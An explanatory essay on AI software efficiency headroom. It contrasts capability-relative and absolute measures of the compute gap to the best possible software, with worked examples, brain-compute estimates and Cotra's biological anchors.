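# Capability-relative and absolute measures of remaining AI software efficiency

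## Training compute, software progress and the question of how much room is left

AI systems improve for two broad reasons: developers use more computation, and they learn to get more out of each unit of it. The second is called software progress. It has a limit, because doing the work of a top scientist takes some minimum amount of computation, however good the software is. Researchers state the distance to that limit in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000.

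Published estimates of the remaining improvement run from about 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to about 17, or from a hundredfold to a hundred-quadrillionfold. Much of that spread comes from ignorance. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, used a staff poll to set the cap on future algorithmic gains in its 2023 forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. The cap has an 80% range of about 2 to 12 OOMs. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, added up rough guesses in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and reached 6 to 16 OOMs, counting from the first AI able to automate AI research fully.

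But the figures also differ because they do not all measure the same thing. Some measure the least compute needed to reach a given capability, and others measure the most capability a given amount of compute could produce. Forethought notes that the gains it allows beyond human learning are of the second kind, and that the room for improvement on the first measure "could be much smaller".

### Compute, software and the curve

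A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Developers train a modern AI model by repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs improve, and training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. The largest training run as of 2023 used roughly 1e25 FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, NVIDIA's H100 chip costs around $30,000 and performs about 1e15 FLOP a second. Running at full speed, one H100 would take more than three centuries to perform 1e25 FLOP, and ten thousand would take about twelve days.

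Software covers everything else that makes a system better, including algorithms, data and training methods. Examples of software progress include the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to the Transformers behind today's language models, and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Many writers call this "algorithmic progress", but Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that name is probably a misnomer because better data may account for most of the gain (*The least understood driver of AI progress*, 2026).

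When capability is plotted against the logarithm of training compute, models of different sizes trained with the same software fall roughly on a rising straight line. Each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by about the same amount. This holds only for some ways of scoring capability. Ho suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index, or the logarithm of the length of task that a model can complete. A test marked out of 100 does not work, because the scores bunch up at the top.

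Better software moves the whole line to the left. Suppose a lab has trained a model with 1e25 FLOP and then finds a way of filtering its data that is worth a factor of three. The lab can describe its good fortune in two ways:

- **The same for less.** It could build the old model again with about 3.3e24 FLOP, a third of what it spent before.
- **More for the same.** It could spend 1e25 FLOP again and get a better model, one that would have cost 3e25 FLOP with the old software.

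The factor of three is the compute-equivalent gain, the ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's at the same performance. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by that gain. In the example, the lab has 3 × 1e25 = 3e25 effective FLOP, although its chips performed only 1e25. If the old software gives capability *f*(*C*) at compute *C*, then software with a gain of *g* gives *f*(*g* × *C*), and both descriptions follow from this expression. Successive gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. A 3x gain is about half an OOM, and two such gains make 9x, or nearly one OOM.

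A compute-equivalent gain is always measured against a reference, and quoting one without the other can mislead badly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that when improvements help more in larger training runs, progress can look unbounded against one older algorithm and non-existent against another. The lab's "3x" is therefore complete only if the lab also names the old software and the amount of compute. Ho also warns that the picture of a line sliding sideways is oversimplified, since new software can change the slope too.

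Distillation shows how the two descriptions can come apart. In distillation a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took only 3% of the compute that had gone into training the original. As "the same for less", that is a gain of more than thirtyfold. Yet a lab whose largest run so far used 1e25 FLOP cannot distil its way to a better model at 1e25 FLOP, because it has no stronger teacher to learn from. As "more for the same", the gain at the frontier is nothing. (The thirtyfold figure is also flattering, since it leaves out the compute that trained the teacher.)

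### Why anyone wants the number

People want estimates of how much room is left mainly because of the debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates while hardware stays constant. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) traces the broader idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The software version gets particular attention because it doesn't need new chip factories, which take years to build, while training a new model takes about three months.

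The returns to research are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress in the loop accelerates if the returns are above one and slows if they are below one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the condition for acceleration into two requirements. AI must take over research tasks fast enough, and it must also get cheaper to run on the tasks it has already taken over. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Because his equations put no ceiling on efficiency, the simulations test whether an acceleration would sustain itself but not how far it would go.

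Forethought's simulation includes a ceiling on software efficiency. Returns start at a median of 1.2 and fall by an equal amount with each doubling of software, reaching zero at the ceiling. They therefore drop below one after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, and progress then slows. If the ceiling were twice as far away, the acceleration would last through twice as many doublings, so both the top speed and the final level would be higher. The steady decline is a modelling choice, which Forethought concedes could be too aggressive or too conservative, but the result depends heavily on the distance to the ceiling. Forethought gives about a 20% chance that an explosion compresses ten years of AI progress into one. It thinks this would require a ceiling more than 10 orders of magnitude away and returns that stay favourable until close to it.

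The other reason to estimate the remaining room is to learn how little compute a given capability could eventually require. Ho worries that shortly after frontier models become able to help novices develop biological weapons, the novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. Faster software progress would make this happen sooner, but it can happen only if the compute requirement can fall far enough. If training a model with some capability takes 1e25 FLOP and better software can cut this by at most 2 OOMs, the remaining 1e23 FLOP would take a single H100 about three years. If software can cut it by 6 OOMs, the same chip would finish in under three hours.

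### Speed and distance

Researchers have measured the speed of software progress far more often than how much progress remains, and the two are easy to confuse because both are expressed in factors of ten. The speed itself is uncertain, and the error bars on the estimates that Ho collected range from around 1.1x to 300x a year. His own best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a main estimate of 6x. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also gives a figure of about 10x a year, but for growth in effective compute, which includes better chips and larger budgets as well as the software progress that Ho estimates.

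None of these rates of progress shows how much improvement is left. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels now run at 50% efficiency, they can improve by at most another factor of two, however quickly engineers have been improving them. Other algorithms have already improved by orders of magnitude and may still have a long way to go.

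The trend can't show how much room is left, so estimates usually use the human brain as a benchmark. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans", which would leave five orders of magnitude of room, and that the upper limit is probably far beyond the brain's efficiency. This approach avoids extrapolation but depends on a very uncertain estimate of how many operations the brain performs.

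Estimates of the remaining room also depend on which end point they use. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the limits of intelligence from the limits of a paradigm. Even the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same compute. Progress could also stall before either limit because of flaws in the particular AI that started the process. A figure for "the best possible software" measures the distance to the furthest of these points, which actual progress may never reach.

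### Training a model and running it

Software can also reduce the compute needed to run a model, called inference compute, separately from the compute needed to train it. As *GATE* explains, training is a fixed cost, because developers can copy a trained model as often as they like without paying to train it again. They pay for inference every time the model is used. More efficient training makes a given model cheaper to create or a better one affordable, while more efficient inference lets developers run more copies on the same chips.

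The literature uses "efficiency" for both training and inference, often without saying which. Tadepalli uses it to mean research output per unit of inference compute, and sets training compute aside entirely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which effective training compute grows by a factor of 1e12 in a decade. It then describes the same scenario as growth by a factor of 1e16, a figure that multiplies effective training compute by inference compute.

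Developers can also substitute inference compute for training compute. A model that thinks for longer, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can match a model trained with more compute. *GATE* estimates that 1 to 2 OOMs of extra inference compute can replace about 1 OOM of training compute, and that the total trade rarely extends beyond a few OOMs. This makes the software efficiency of reasoning models hard to measure. They reach a given result with less training compute but use more inference compute on every answer, so a measure that counts only training compute will attribute the whole difference to better software.

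The trade also means that a tenfold increase in effective compute can have different practical effects. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* describes one possible use of the increase once AI systems match top human experts: three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and each better by a little over one standard deviation of ability within a human profession. The essay describes the error bars on the last figure as huge. A lab could instead use the whole increase to improve quality, or to run more copies.

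Most estimates of how much AI software efficiency can still improve consider only training efficiency. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) reaches its central estimate of about 12 orders of magnitude this way, and adds that other kinds of gains would probably raise the total somewhat.

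## Two ways to define the room left

Every estimate of the remaining room compares two curves, which show how capability rises with training compute under today's software and under the best possible software. A figure in orders of magnitude is the horizontal gap between the curves, which may vary with the level of capability. The capability-relative measure is the gap at a chosen level of capability. The absolute measure is the gap at the level the best software would reach with a chosen amount of compute.

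An efficiency improvement can be read both as the same performance for less input and as better performance for the same input. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made this distinction for data. It calls the first reading the access effect, because people with less data can now reach a given performance, and the second the performance effect. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) applied both effects to compute in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. On their graph of performance against spending, the access effect is a shift of the curve to the left and the performance effect is a shift upwards. Because the horizontal axis is in dollars, the shifts include cheaper chips as well as better software. Both contributed to the fall in the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled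 photographs, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

### The definitions

Let *N*(*K*, *s*) be the least training compute, in FLOP, that software *s* needs to reach capability level *K*. Call the starting software "now" and the best possible software "best". Fixed-capability headroom at level *K* is

*D*(*K*) = log10( *N*(*K*, now) / *N*(*K*, best) )

If today's software needs 1e28 FLOP to reach some level and the best software needs 1e24, the ratio is 10,000 and *D* is 4 OOMs. *D* stands for "downwards", Forethought's name for this direction.

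Fixed-compute headroom begins as a level of capability. Let *K*∗(*C*) be the highest level that the best software can reach with a budget of *C* FLOP. This level is a complete answer to the question of what the best software could do with the budget, but it comes in units of capability, and researchers have no agreed unit. To get a figure in OOMs, one asks how much compute today's software would need to reach the same level:

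*U*(*C*) = log10( *N*(*K*∗(*C*), now) / *C* )

Suppose the best software could use 1e28 FLOP to train a model that today's methods would need 1e34 FLOP to match. Then *U*, for "upwards", is 6 OOMs. Nobody has to build the 1e34-FLOP model, because it serves only as a unit of measurement.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same approach to define effective compute. It compares the compute used to train 2018 models with the compute needed to scale up 2012 methods to the same capability. By this definition, the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute and a 25-fold increase in efficiency. But the 25-fold figure came from image classification, where researchers had tracked how much less compute newer methods needed to match the performance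 of a 2012 model. This measures efficiency at a fixed capability, so it can replace a comparison with scaled-up 2012 methods only if the two measures agree.

The word "best" in these definitions need not refer to a single program. *N*(*K*, best) is the lowest cost at each level, whichever software achieves it, and different software may win at different scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering the training data helps when compute is scarce and hurts when there is enough of it. If so, the best recipe for a small training run filters its data and the best recipe for a huge one leaves the data alone. The curve for the best software runs along the top of all the individual curves. (The same goes for "now", which means the best existing recipe at each scale.)

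One also can't find the best software by multiplying the gains from separate improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an experiment in which researchers reversed four changes that developers had made to the Transformer since 2017. The gains measured one at a time multiplied to 3.55x (0.55 OOMs), but the four changes together gave a gain of only 1.33x (0.12 OOMs).

### One gap, read at two heights

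The two measures are closely related. Assume that with the best software more compute always buys at least a little more capability. Then the least compute with which the best software can reach *K*∗(*C*) is *C* itself. If it could get there with less, the compute left over would take it higher, and *K*∗(*C*) would not be the highest level within the budget. So

*N*(*K*∗(*C*), best) = *C*

Now take the definition of *D*, put *K*∗(*C*) in place of *K*, and replace the denominator with *C*. The result is the definition of *U*:

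*D*(*K*∗(*C*)) = log10( *N*(*K*∗(*C*), now) / *C* ) = *U*(*C*)

Fixed-compute headroom at a budget is therefore the fixed-capability headroom at the level the best software reaches with that budget. On a graph with capability on the vertical axis and the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis, any figure in OOMs is a horizontal distance. *D* at human level is the horizontal distance between the curves at that level. *U* at 1e28 FLOP is the horizontal distance at the capability the best software reaches with 1e28 FLOP, which is above human level if the best software needs less than 1e28 FLOP to reach human level. The vertical distance between the curves at 1e28 FLOP is the capability gained at that budget, measured in units of capability.

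*D* and *U* therefore agree at every level and every budget only if the horizontal distance between the curves is the same at all heights. The curves are then parallel in log compute, meaning that one is a copy of the other shifted sideways, but they don't have to be straight.

However, the same distance in OOMs can bring different gains in capability. Pilz and colleagues point out that classifiers of handwritten digits have scored above 99% since the early 2000s. Near such a ceiling, both curves are almost flat. Software that cut the compute needed for any score by 4 OOMs would mean 4 OOMs of headroom on both measures, but would raise the score at a fixed budget by less than one percentage point.

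Many models of AI progress treat the curves as parallel because they represent software by a single efficiency multiplier. *GATE* does this and acknowledges the limitation. It gives the hypothetical example of an innovation that halves the compute for a model with 1e5 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and cuts it tenfold for a model with 1e15. It adds that software progress may lower the cost of existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier, a difference that a single multiplier cannot represent.

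*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also assumes parallel lines, so it can illustrate how a capability gain converts into OOMs. Its main estimate is that better software adds 0.297 units a year on the paper's capability scale at fixed training compute. With software fixed, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units. Dividing 0.297 by 0.39 gives about 0.77 OOMs a year, or the paper's figure of about 6x.

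The division depends on the slope of the existing curve, which is uncertain. The paper estimated it from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and got values from 0.28 to 0.46 units per tenfold increase. The same gain of 0.297 units would correspond to 12x a year with the shallowest slope and 4.4x with the steepest. An error in the slope therefore causes an error in *U*, even when the estimate of the capability gain is right.

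### A worked example

Suppose today's software reaches human level with 1e28 FLOP, and define one unit of capability as what it gains from each tenfold increase in compute. It then reaches one unit above human level with 1e29 and two units above with 1e30. Suppose also that the best possible software reaches human level with 1e24 FLOP and gains *b* units per tenfold increase. (The two amounts of compute echo a calculation by Forethought, in which AI able to automate AI research takes 1e28 FLOP to train and a human lifetime of learning takes 1e24. Forethought does not regard human learning as the limit.)

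*D* at human level is 4 OOMs, whatever *b* is. With 1e28 FLOP, the best software has four tenfold steps more compute than it needs for human level, so it ends up 4*b* units above that level. Today's software reaches human level at 1e28 FLOP and gains one unit per tenfold step, so it needs 4*b* more steps to catch up. *U* at 1e28 is therefore 4*b* OOMs.

| Units the best software gains per tenfold compute (*b*) | Level it reaches with 1e28 FLOP | Compute today's software needs for that level | *U* at 1e28 FLOP | *D* at human level |
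|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 units above human | 1e30 FLOP | 2 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| 1 | 4 units above human | 1e32 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| 1.5 | 6 units above human | 1e34 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 4 OOMs |

The compute needed for human level could fall by 4 OOMs in each of these cases, so that figure alone can't distinguish them. But the best use of 1e28 FLOP is worth a hundred times today's in one case and a million times today's in another.

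The headroom also changes with the budget. *U*(*C*) is 4 + (*b* − 1) × (log10 *C* − 24), so each extra OOM of budget changes the headroom by *b* − 1. At 1e24 FLOP it is 4 OOMs for every *b*, because the best software is then exactly at human level and both measures give the gap at the same capability level. At 1e26 it is 3, 4 or 5 OOMs for the three values of *b*, and at 1e30 it is 1, 4 or 7.

With *b* at 0.5, the lines meet at 1e32 FLOP. Beyond that point, today's software would beat the supposed best, which is impossible by definition, so the best curve would have to follow today's curve. The headroom at those budgets would be zero, although the compute needed to reach human level could still fall by 4 OOMs.

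In this example, the phrase "the gain at 1e28 FLOP" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which software uses the 1e28 FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of the old method's compute. If the gain at *C* is *g*(*C*), the new method needs only *C*/*g*(*C*) to match the old method at *C*. When *b* is 1.5 and today's software uses 1e28 FLOP, the best software can match it with 1e24, so the gain is 4 OOMs. If the best software uses 1e28 FLOP instead, today's would need 1e34 to match it, so the gain is 6 OOMs. Both are correct values of *g*, the first at 1e28 FLOP and the second at 1e34.

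### When no amount of compute is enough

*D* has an upper bound because no training run uses less than one FLOP. In the example, *D* at human level could never exceed 28 OOMs, and the true bound must be far tighter. Forethought observes that nobody could train human-level AI with the compute of one GPT-4 forward pass, a single run of data through the finished network. *U* has no such bound, because today's software might need any amount of compute to match a better method, even an infinite amount.

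For example, suppose *b* is still 1, but today's software improves as before only up to 1e30 FLOP, where it is two units above human level, and gains nothing from further compute. The best software still reaches four units above human level with 1e28 FLOP. Today's software never reaches that level, so *N*(*K*∗, now) has no finite value there. Neither does *U*, because it measures the best software by how much compute today's software would need to match it. But the capability gain at 1e28 FLOP is still four units, and *D* at human level is still 4 OOMs.

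*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes the same edge case in its own definition of compute-equivalent gain, which may be undefined where an algorithm stops improving. Some real methods appear unable to reach certain capabilities at any scale. In the example, *U* is 4 OOMs up to a budget of 1e26 FLOP and infinite beyond it. With that budget, the best software reaches two units above human level.

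A curve that flattens without stopping can greatly increase *U*. If today's software kept gaining a tenth of a unit per tenfold increase in compute after 1e30 FLOP, it would need another twenty OOMs to climb the last two units. It would then match the best software at 1e50 FLOP, and *U* at 1e28 would be 22 OOMs, even though the best software would be no better than it was when *U* was 4. A very large upward figure can thus reflect the weakness of today's methods at enormous scales, and readers can tell only if the capability gain is stated alongside it.

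The two measures also differ in how much of them anyone can observe. For a capability that AI already has, *N*(*K*, now) is known, at least inside the company that trained the model, and only the best software's requirement is a guess. For *U* at a frontier budget, both parts are guesses, because one must also extend today's curve to levels that no model has reached. Anson Ho of Epoch AI makes the related point that historical data cannot show what would have happened if a lab had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of the time. With *b* at 1.5, the worked example extrapolates much further, assuming that today's trend holds up to 1e34 FLOP, a million times the compute today's software needs to reach human level.

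### What a figure has to state

A complete headroom figure specifies the starting software, the capability or budget that stays fixed, the kind of compute (training or running) and the meaning of "best possible". Two figures that differ on any of these estimate different quantities. For example, a complete figure might be that the best software physics allows would reach human level with 1e24 FLOP of training compute, 4 OOMs less than the 1e28 FLOP that the starting software needs.

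The starting software matters because every improvement already made reduces what remains. Forethought has published two estimates that both put a human lifetime of learning at 1e24 FLOP. One starts from a hypothetical GPT-6 that takes 1e29 FLOP to train, which leaves a gap of about 5 OOMs. The other starts from AI that takes 1e28 FLOP, which leaves a gap of 4. Forethought also adds 3 OOMs to the distance in a version of its simulation that begins before AI can automate AI research, so the range of 6 to 16 OOMs becomes 9 to 19.

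Anyone giving a figure should state which capability or budget it holds fixed, since the gap can vary with both. Fixing a capability level also requires a way to measure it. Pilz and colleagues separate performance, such as a model's error on a test set, from capabilities, such as the real problems it can solve. Capabilities are harder to quantify and may appear abruptly. The choice of measure affects what counts as an improvement. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* score models by how well they predict text. Training a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful, but by that measure it saves no compute.

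Training efficiency and running efficiency can improve by different factors. Forethought considers a discovery that lets developers make a model ten times smaller with no loss of performance. Running the model then takes a tenth of the computation. Training it takes a hundredth, because each example takes a tenth of the computation and, by the usual rule for matching data to model size, the smaller model needs a tenth as many examples. If all future gains were of this kind, 4 OOMs of headroom in training efficiency would correspond to 2 OOMs in running efficiency. Other improvements help both equally, so Forethought expects a fourfold gain in training efficiency to bring between a twofold and a fourfold gain in running efficiency.

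"Software" can also be measured in different units. In Forethought's simulation, a doubling of software is any improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Better training also makes each copy more capable, so Forethought assumes that software in this sense has recently doubled every three months, while training efficiency has doubled every six. On these assumptions, one OOM of training efficiency equals two OOMs of "software".

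"Best possible" might mean the physical limit, which no software could pass on any machine, or a practical limit set by the chips and experiments available. Forethought mentions that many OOMs of improvement might require experiments too large to run on a fixed stock of hardware. It also notes that evolution shaped the brain's hardware and its learning algorithm together, whereas an AI improving its software on existing chips couldn't change the chips. Time also limits what is practical, and a FLOP count doesn't measure it. As *GATE* explains, a network learns in steps that each depend on the one before, so extra chips can't speed up all of the work. The method that needs the fewest FLOP might therefore be too slow to use if it has to perform them strictly one after another.

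Finally, "best possible" might mean the best that anyone will find by some date. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* treats this separately from the limit. It takes a historical rate of 0.4 OOMs a year from computer vision, multiplies it by a guess at how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI will be, and lets efficiency grow until it nears the limit. With a multiplier of one and no slowdown before the limit, ten years of progress would cover 4 OOMs, a third of the distance to a limit 12 OOMs away, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range. Efficiency would reach a limit 2 OOMs away in five years, so the ten-year forecast would equal the limit.

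## Human level as the fixed capability

Researchers who estimate fixed-capability headroom usually fix the capability at human level, because the brain provides evidence about how little compute the best software would need. People reach that level by learning for a finite number of years with a brain that does a finite amount of processing, and Epoch AI describes the brain as a "proof of concept". Nobody knows whether any amount of compute would be enough for a capability that has never existed.

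If a person's learning amounts to 1e24 FLOP, then at least one way of learning reaches human level with 1e24 FLOP. The best software needs no more than that and might need far less, so comparing AI with the brain gives only a lower bound on *D* at human level.

### A lifetime of learning in FLOP

The figure of 1e24 FLOP comes from a short multiplication. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, supposes that an intelligent person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity, and that the brain performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP a second. The product is 1e24. (TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.)

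Almost all the uncertainty is in the brain's rate of computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating it. The method he trusts most is based on the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 1e13 to 2e15 signals a second. At one FLOP per signal, the low end is 1e13 FLOP a second, the bottom of the range Carlsmith finds plausible. The top of his range, 1e17, would allow about fifty FLOP per signal at 2e15 signals a second.

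Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts less than a 10% chance on more than 1e21 being required. He stresses that these estimates of sufficient compute are not direct guides to the minimum, since the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. A proof of concept requires only a sufficient amount, not the minimum.

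The evidence behind these numbers is thin, and Carlsmith says that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. He also suspects that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates.

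Multiplying Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing rate by 1e9 seconds gives 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP for a lifetime of learning. An AI that took 1e28 FLOP to train would be 2 to 6 OOMs less efficient than a person. Forethought gives the same 2 to 6 OOM range for AI able to automate AI research, but means it to cover uncertainty about the AI's training compute as well. Uncertainty about the brain's rate alone could account for that whole range, so a range that covered both uncertainties would have to be wider.

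If the brain's rate were as high as 1e21 FLOP per second, a lifetime of learning would take 1e30 FLOP. A human-level AI trained with 1e28 FLOP would already learn more efficiently than a person, so the comparison would no longer show that any headroom remained.

### The AI at the other end

The gap depends just as much on the starting AI. Forethought assumes 1e28 FLOP in what it calls a toy calculation. That is a tenth of what Epoch AI estimated the biggest AI lab could use for a training run by the end of the decade, so it reflects how much compute a lab might have rather than how much the task requires. The table shows how the gap changes if the starting AI takes 1e26 FLOP instead.

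| Brain's FLOP per second | Lifetime of learning | Gap if the AI takes 1e26 FLOP | Gap if the AI takes 1e28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
| 1e15 | 1e24 FLOP | 2 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| 1e17 | 1e26 FLOP | none | 2 OOMs |

If a lab could automate AI research with a training run of 1e26 FLOP, the central estimate of the gap would be 2 OOMs instead of 4. Software could still improve just as far in the end, because the other 2 OOMs of improvement would already have happened. Any estimate of the room left after some milestone is therefore partly a forecast of how efficient software will be at that milestone.

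If the central estimate is roughly right, software was almost certainly less efficient than the brain in the past. Google trained PaLM, a language model released in 2022, with about 2.5e24 FLOP. That is more than twice the figure for a human lifetime, yet PaLM was far from able to do the work of a human expert.

### Which human, and at what?

"Human level" can mean several things. Carlsmith considers the cognitive tasks that the human brain can perform. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. Very few people could do all three, and most couldn't do any.

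The estimate of 1e24 FLOP is about the same whether the person is average or exceptional, because the best scientists also learned what they know in a few decades with a human brain. But today's software needs more compute to match an exceptional person than an average one, so the gap is larger when the standard is higher.

Breadth changes the human figure, because one lifetime produces one specialist. Suppose the AI had to match specialists in a hundred fields, and learning one field didn't help with another. If it learned as efficiently as a person, it would need a hundred lifetimes of learning, or 1e26 FLOP, and the gap to 1e28 FLOP would fall from 4 OOMs to 2. In reality a lot carries over between fields, so the adjustment should be smaller.

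An AI that had to match only one kind of specialist could skip much of what people learn. Forethought points out that a machine learning expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused, relevant learning, and probably much less when averaged over a lifetime. It estimates that leaving out the rest would reduce the compute needed by a factor of at least 3 to 10. By that estimate, the learning that matters for AI research takes at most 1e23 to 3e23 FLOP.

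Published estimates also use different fixed capabilities. Cotra's is a model that would be transformative if people ran many copies of it. Forethought's is AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Neither is quite the same as matching a person, and the two may have different training requirements even with the same software.

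### Does evolution count as training?

Newborn brains already have some structure, which Cotra suggests may include some grasp of faces, how language is organized and how objects behave. Evolution produced this structure, and counting evolution as part of the training greatly changes the answer.

Cotra estimates evolution's computation by adding up the activity of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumes that about 1e21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 1e4 FLOP a second. Together they would have performed 1e25 FLOP a second, or 1e41 FLOP over roughly 1e16 seconds of evolution. This is 17 OOMs more than a single lifetime.

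*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains the difference between the lifetime and evolution figures as a disagreement about where most of intelligence comes from. The lifetime figure is based on the view that most of it comes from the way a brain learns, and the evolution figure on the view that most of it comes from the search that produced the brain's initial structure and its way of learning.

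The lifetime figure is the relevant one for how efficient software could become, because the brain's inborn structure counts as software, and the least training compute a capability needs does not include the compute used to find that software. Evolution's 1e41 FLOP corresponds to the research that led to a training method, so it is relevant to how hard such a method might be to find. Even for that purpose the estimate is incomplete, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* discusses whether to include it. If simulating the surroundings took about as much computation as simulating the animals, as is roughly the case for game-playing AI and the games it plays, the total would only double.

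However, if nothing inborn counts as training, a program could contain all the weights of a trained model and need no training at all. Forethought mentions a milder version, in which AI researchers write knowledge directly into a system instead of having it learn. The human genome holds about 7.5e8 bytes, by Cotra's figure, which is far too little to specify 1e14 or more synapses one by one. To say how little training human level could require, we need a similar limit on what the software may contain before training begins.

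### Does the AI have to run as cheaply as a brain?

The brain also runs on about 1e15 FLOP a second once it has learned, and an AI may need more than that to reach human level. Forethought assumes that its starting AI matches a human expert per unit of running compute. A lab with 1e21 FLOP a second could then run a million human equivalents. That is 1,000 for each of 1,000 human researchers, close to the 30 copies at 30 times human speed in Forethought's definition. In the main estimates, Cotra instead assumes that a transformative model would run on about 1e16 FLOP a second, ten times the brain's rate.

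*GATE* estimates that 1 to 2 OOMs of extra running compute can replace 1 OOM of training compute. Suppose an AI trained with 1e28 FLOP matched a human expert only when it used ten times the brain's FLOP per second. To match the expert at the brain's rate, the same software would need another 0.5 to 1 OOM of training compute. Its training compute would then exceed that of a human lifetime by 4.5 to 5 OOMs instead of 4.

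### Cotra's caps

Cotra's forecast contains the clearest estimates of how far the compute for a fixed capability could fall. She first estimated in six ways how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 software. She calls these six approaches anchors because each starts from a biological quantity. She then set a limit on how much software improvements could reduce each requirement by 2100.

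She starts her lifetime anchor at 1e24 FLOP and shifts it up by 3 OOMs, an amount she calls somewhat arbitrary. She did this partly because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays *StarCraft*, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. A comparison also suggested that human technologies tend to cost 3 to 5 OOMs more to make than their natural counterparts. The shift gave a median of 1e27 FLOP. She then lowered the probability of requirements that companies could already afford, since they would probably have built such a model by then, which raised the median to 1e28.

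The evolution anchor stays at 1e41 FLOP. The genome anchor assumes a model needs only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Three neural network anchors start from the brain's running compute and estimate how much training a network of that size would need. They differ in how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback, from seconds to years.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 software | Time for software to halve it | Most it can fall by 2100 |
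|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 FLOP | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Neural network, short feedback | 1e31 FLOP | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
| Genome | 3e33 FLOP | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
| Neural network, medium feedback | 3e34 FLOP | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
| Neural network, long feedback | 1e38 FLOP | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | 1e41 FLOP | 2 years | 5 OOMs |

The caps affect each requirement's final value more than the halving times do. If the lifetime requirement kept halving every 3.5 years, it would fall by almost 7 OOMs between 2020 and 2100, but the cap limits the fall to 2 OOMs, from 1e28 to 1e26 FLOP. Halving every two years would reduce the evolution requirement by 12 OOMs over the same period, but its cap of 5 OOMs leaves it at 1e36 FLOP.

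Cotra assumes that software has more room to improve when the problem looks harder, so anchors with higher starting requirements have higher caps. But the caps rise much more slowly than the requirements. From the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor, the requirement grows by 13 OOMs and the cap by only 3.

These caps are judgements about what researchers will manage to find by 2100, which is why Cotra allows 2 OOMs from a start of 1e28 FLOP, while Forethought counts 4 to reach human efficiency from the same start. The caps can't be physical limits. If the evolution anchor is right and the software of 2020 would need 1e41 FLOP, people still learn what they know with about 1e24, so there would be room for at least 17 OOMs of improvement, far more than the cap of 5. Even the lifetime anchor ends at 1e26, a hundred times what a human lifetime takes.

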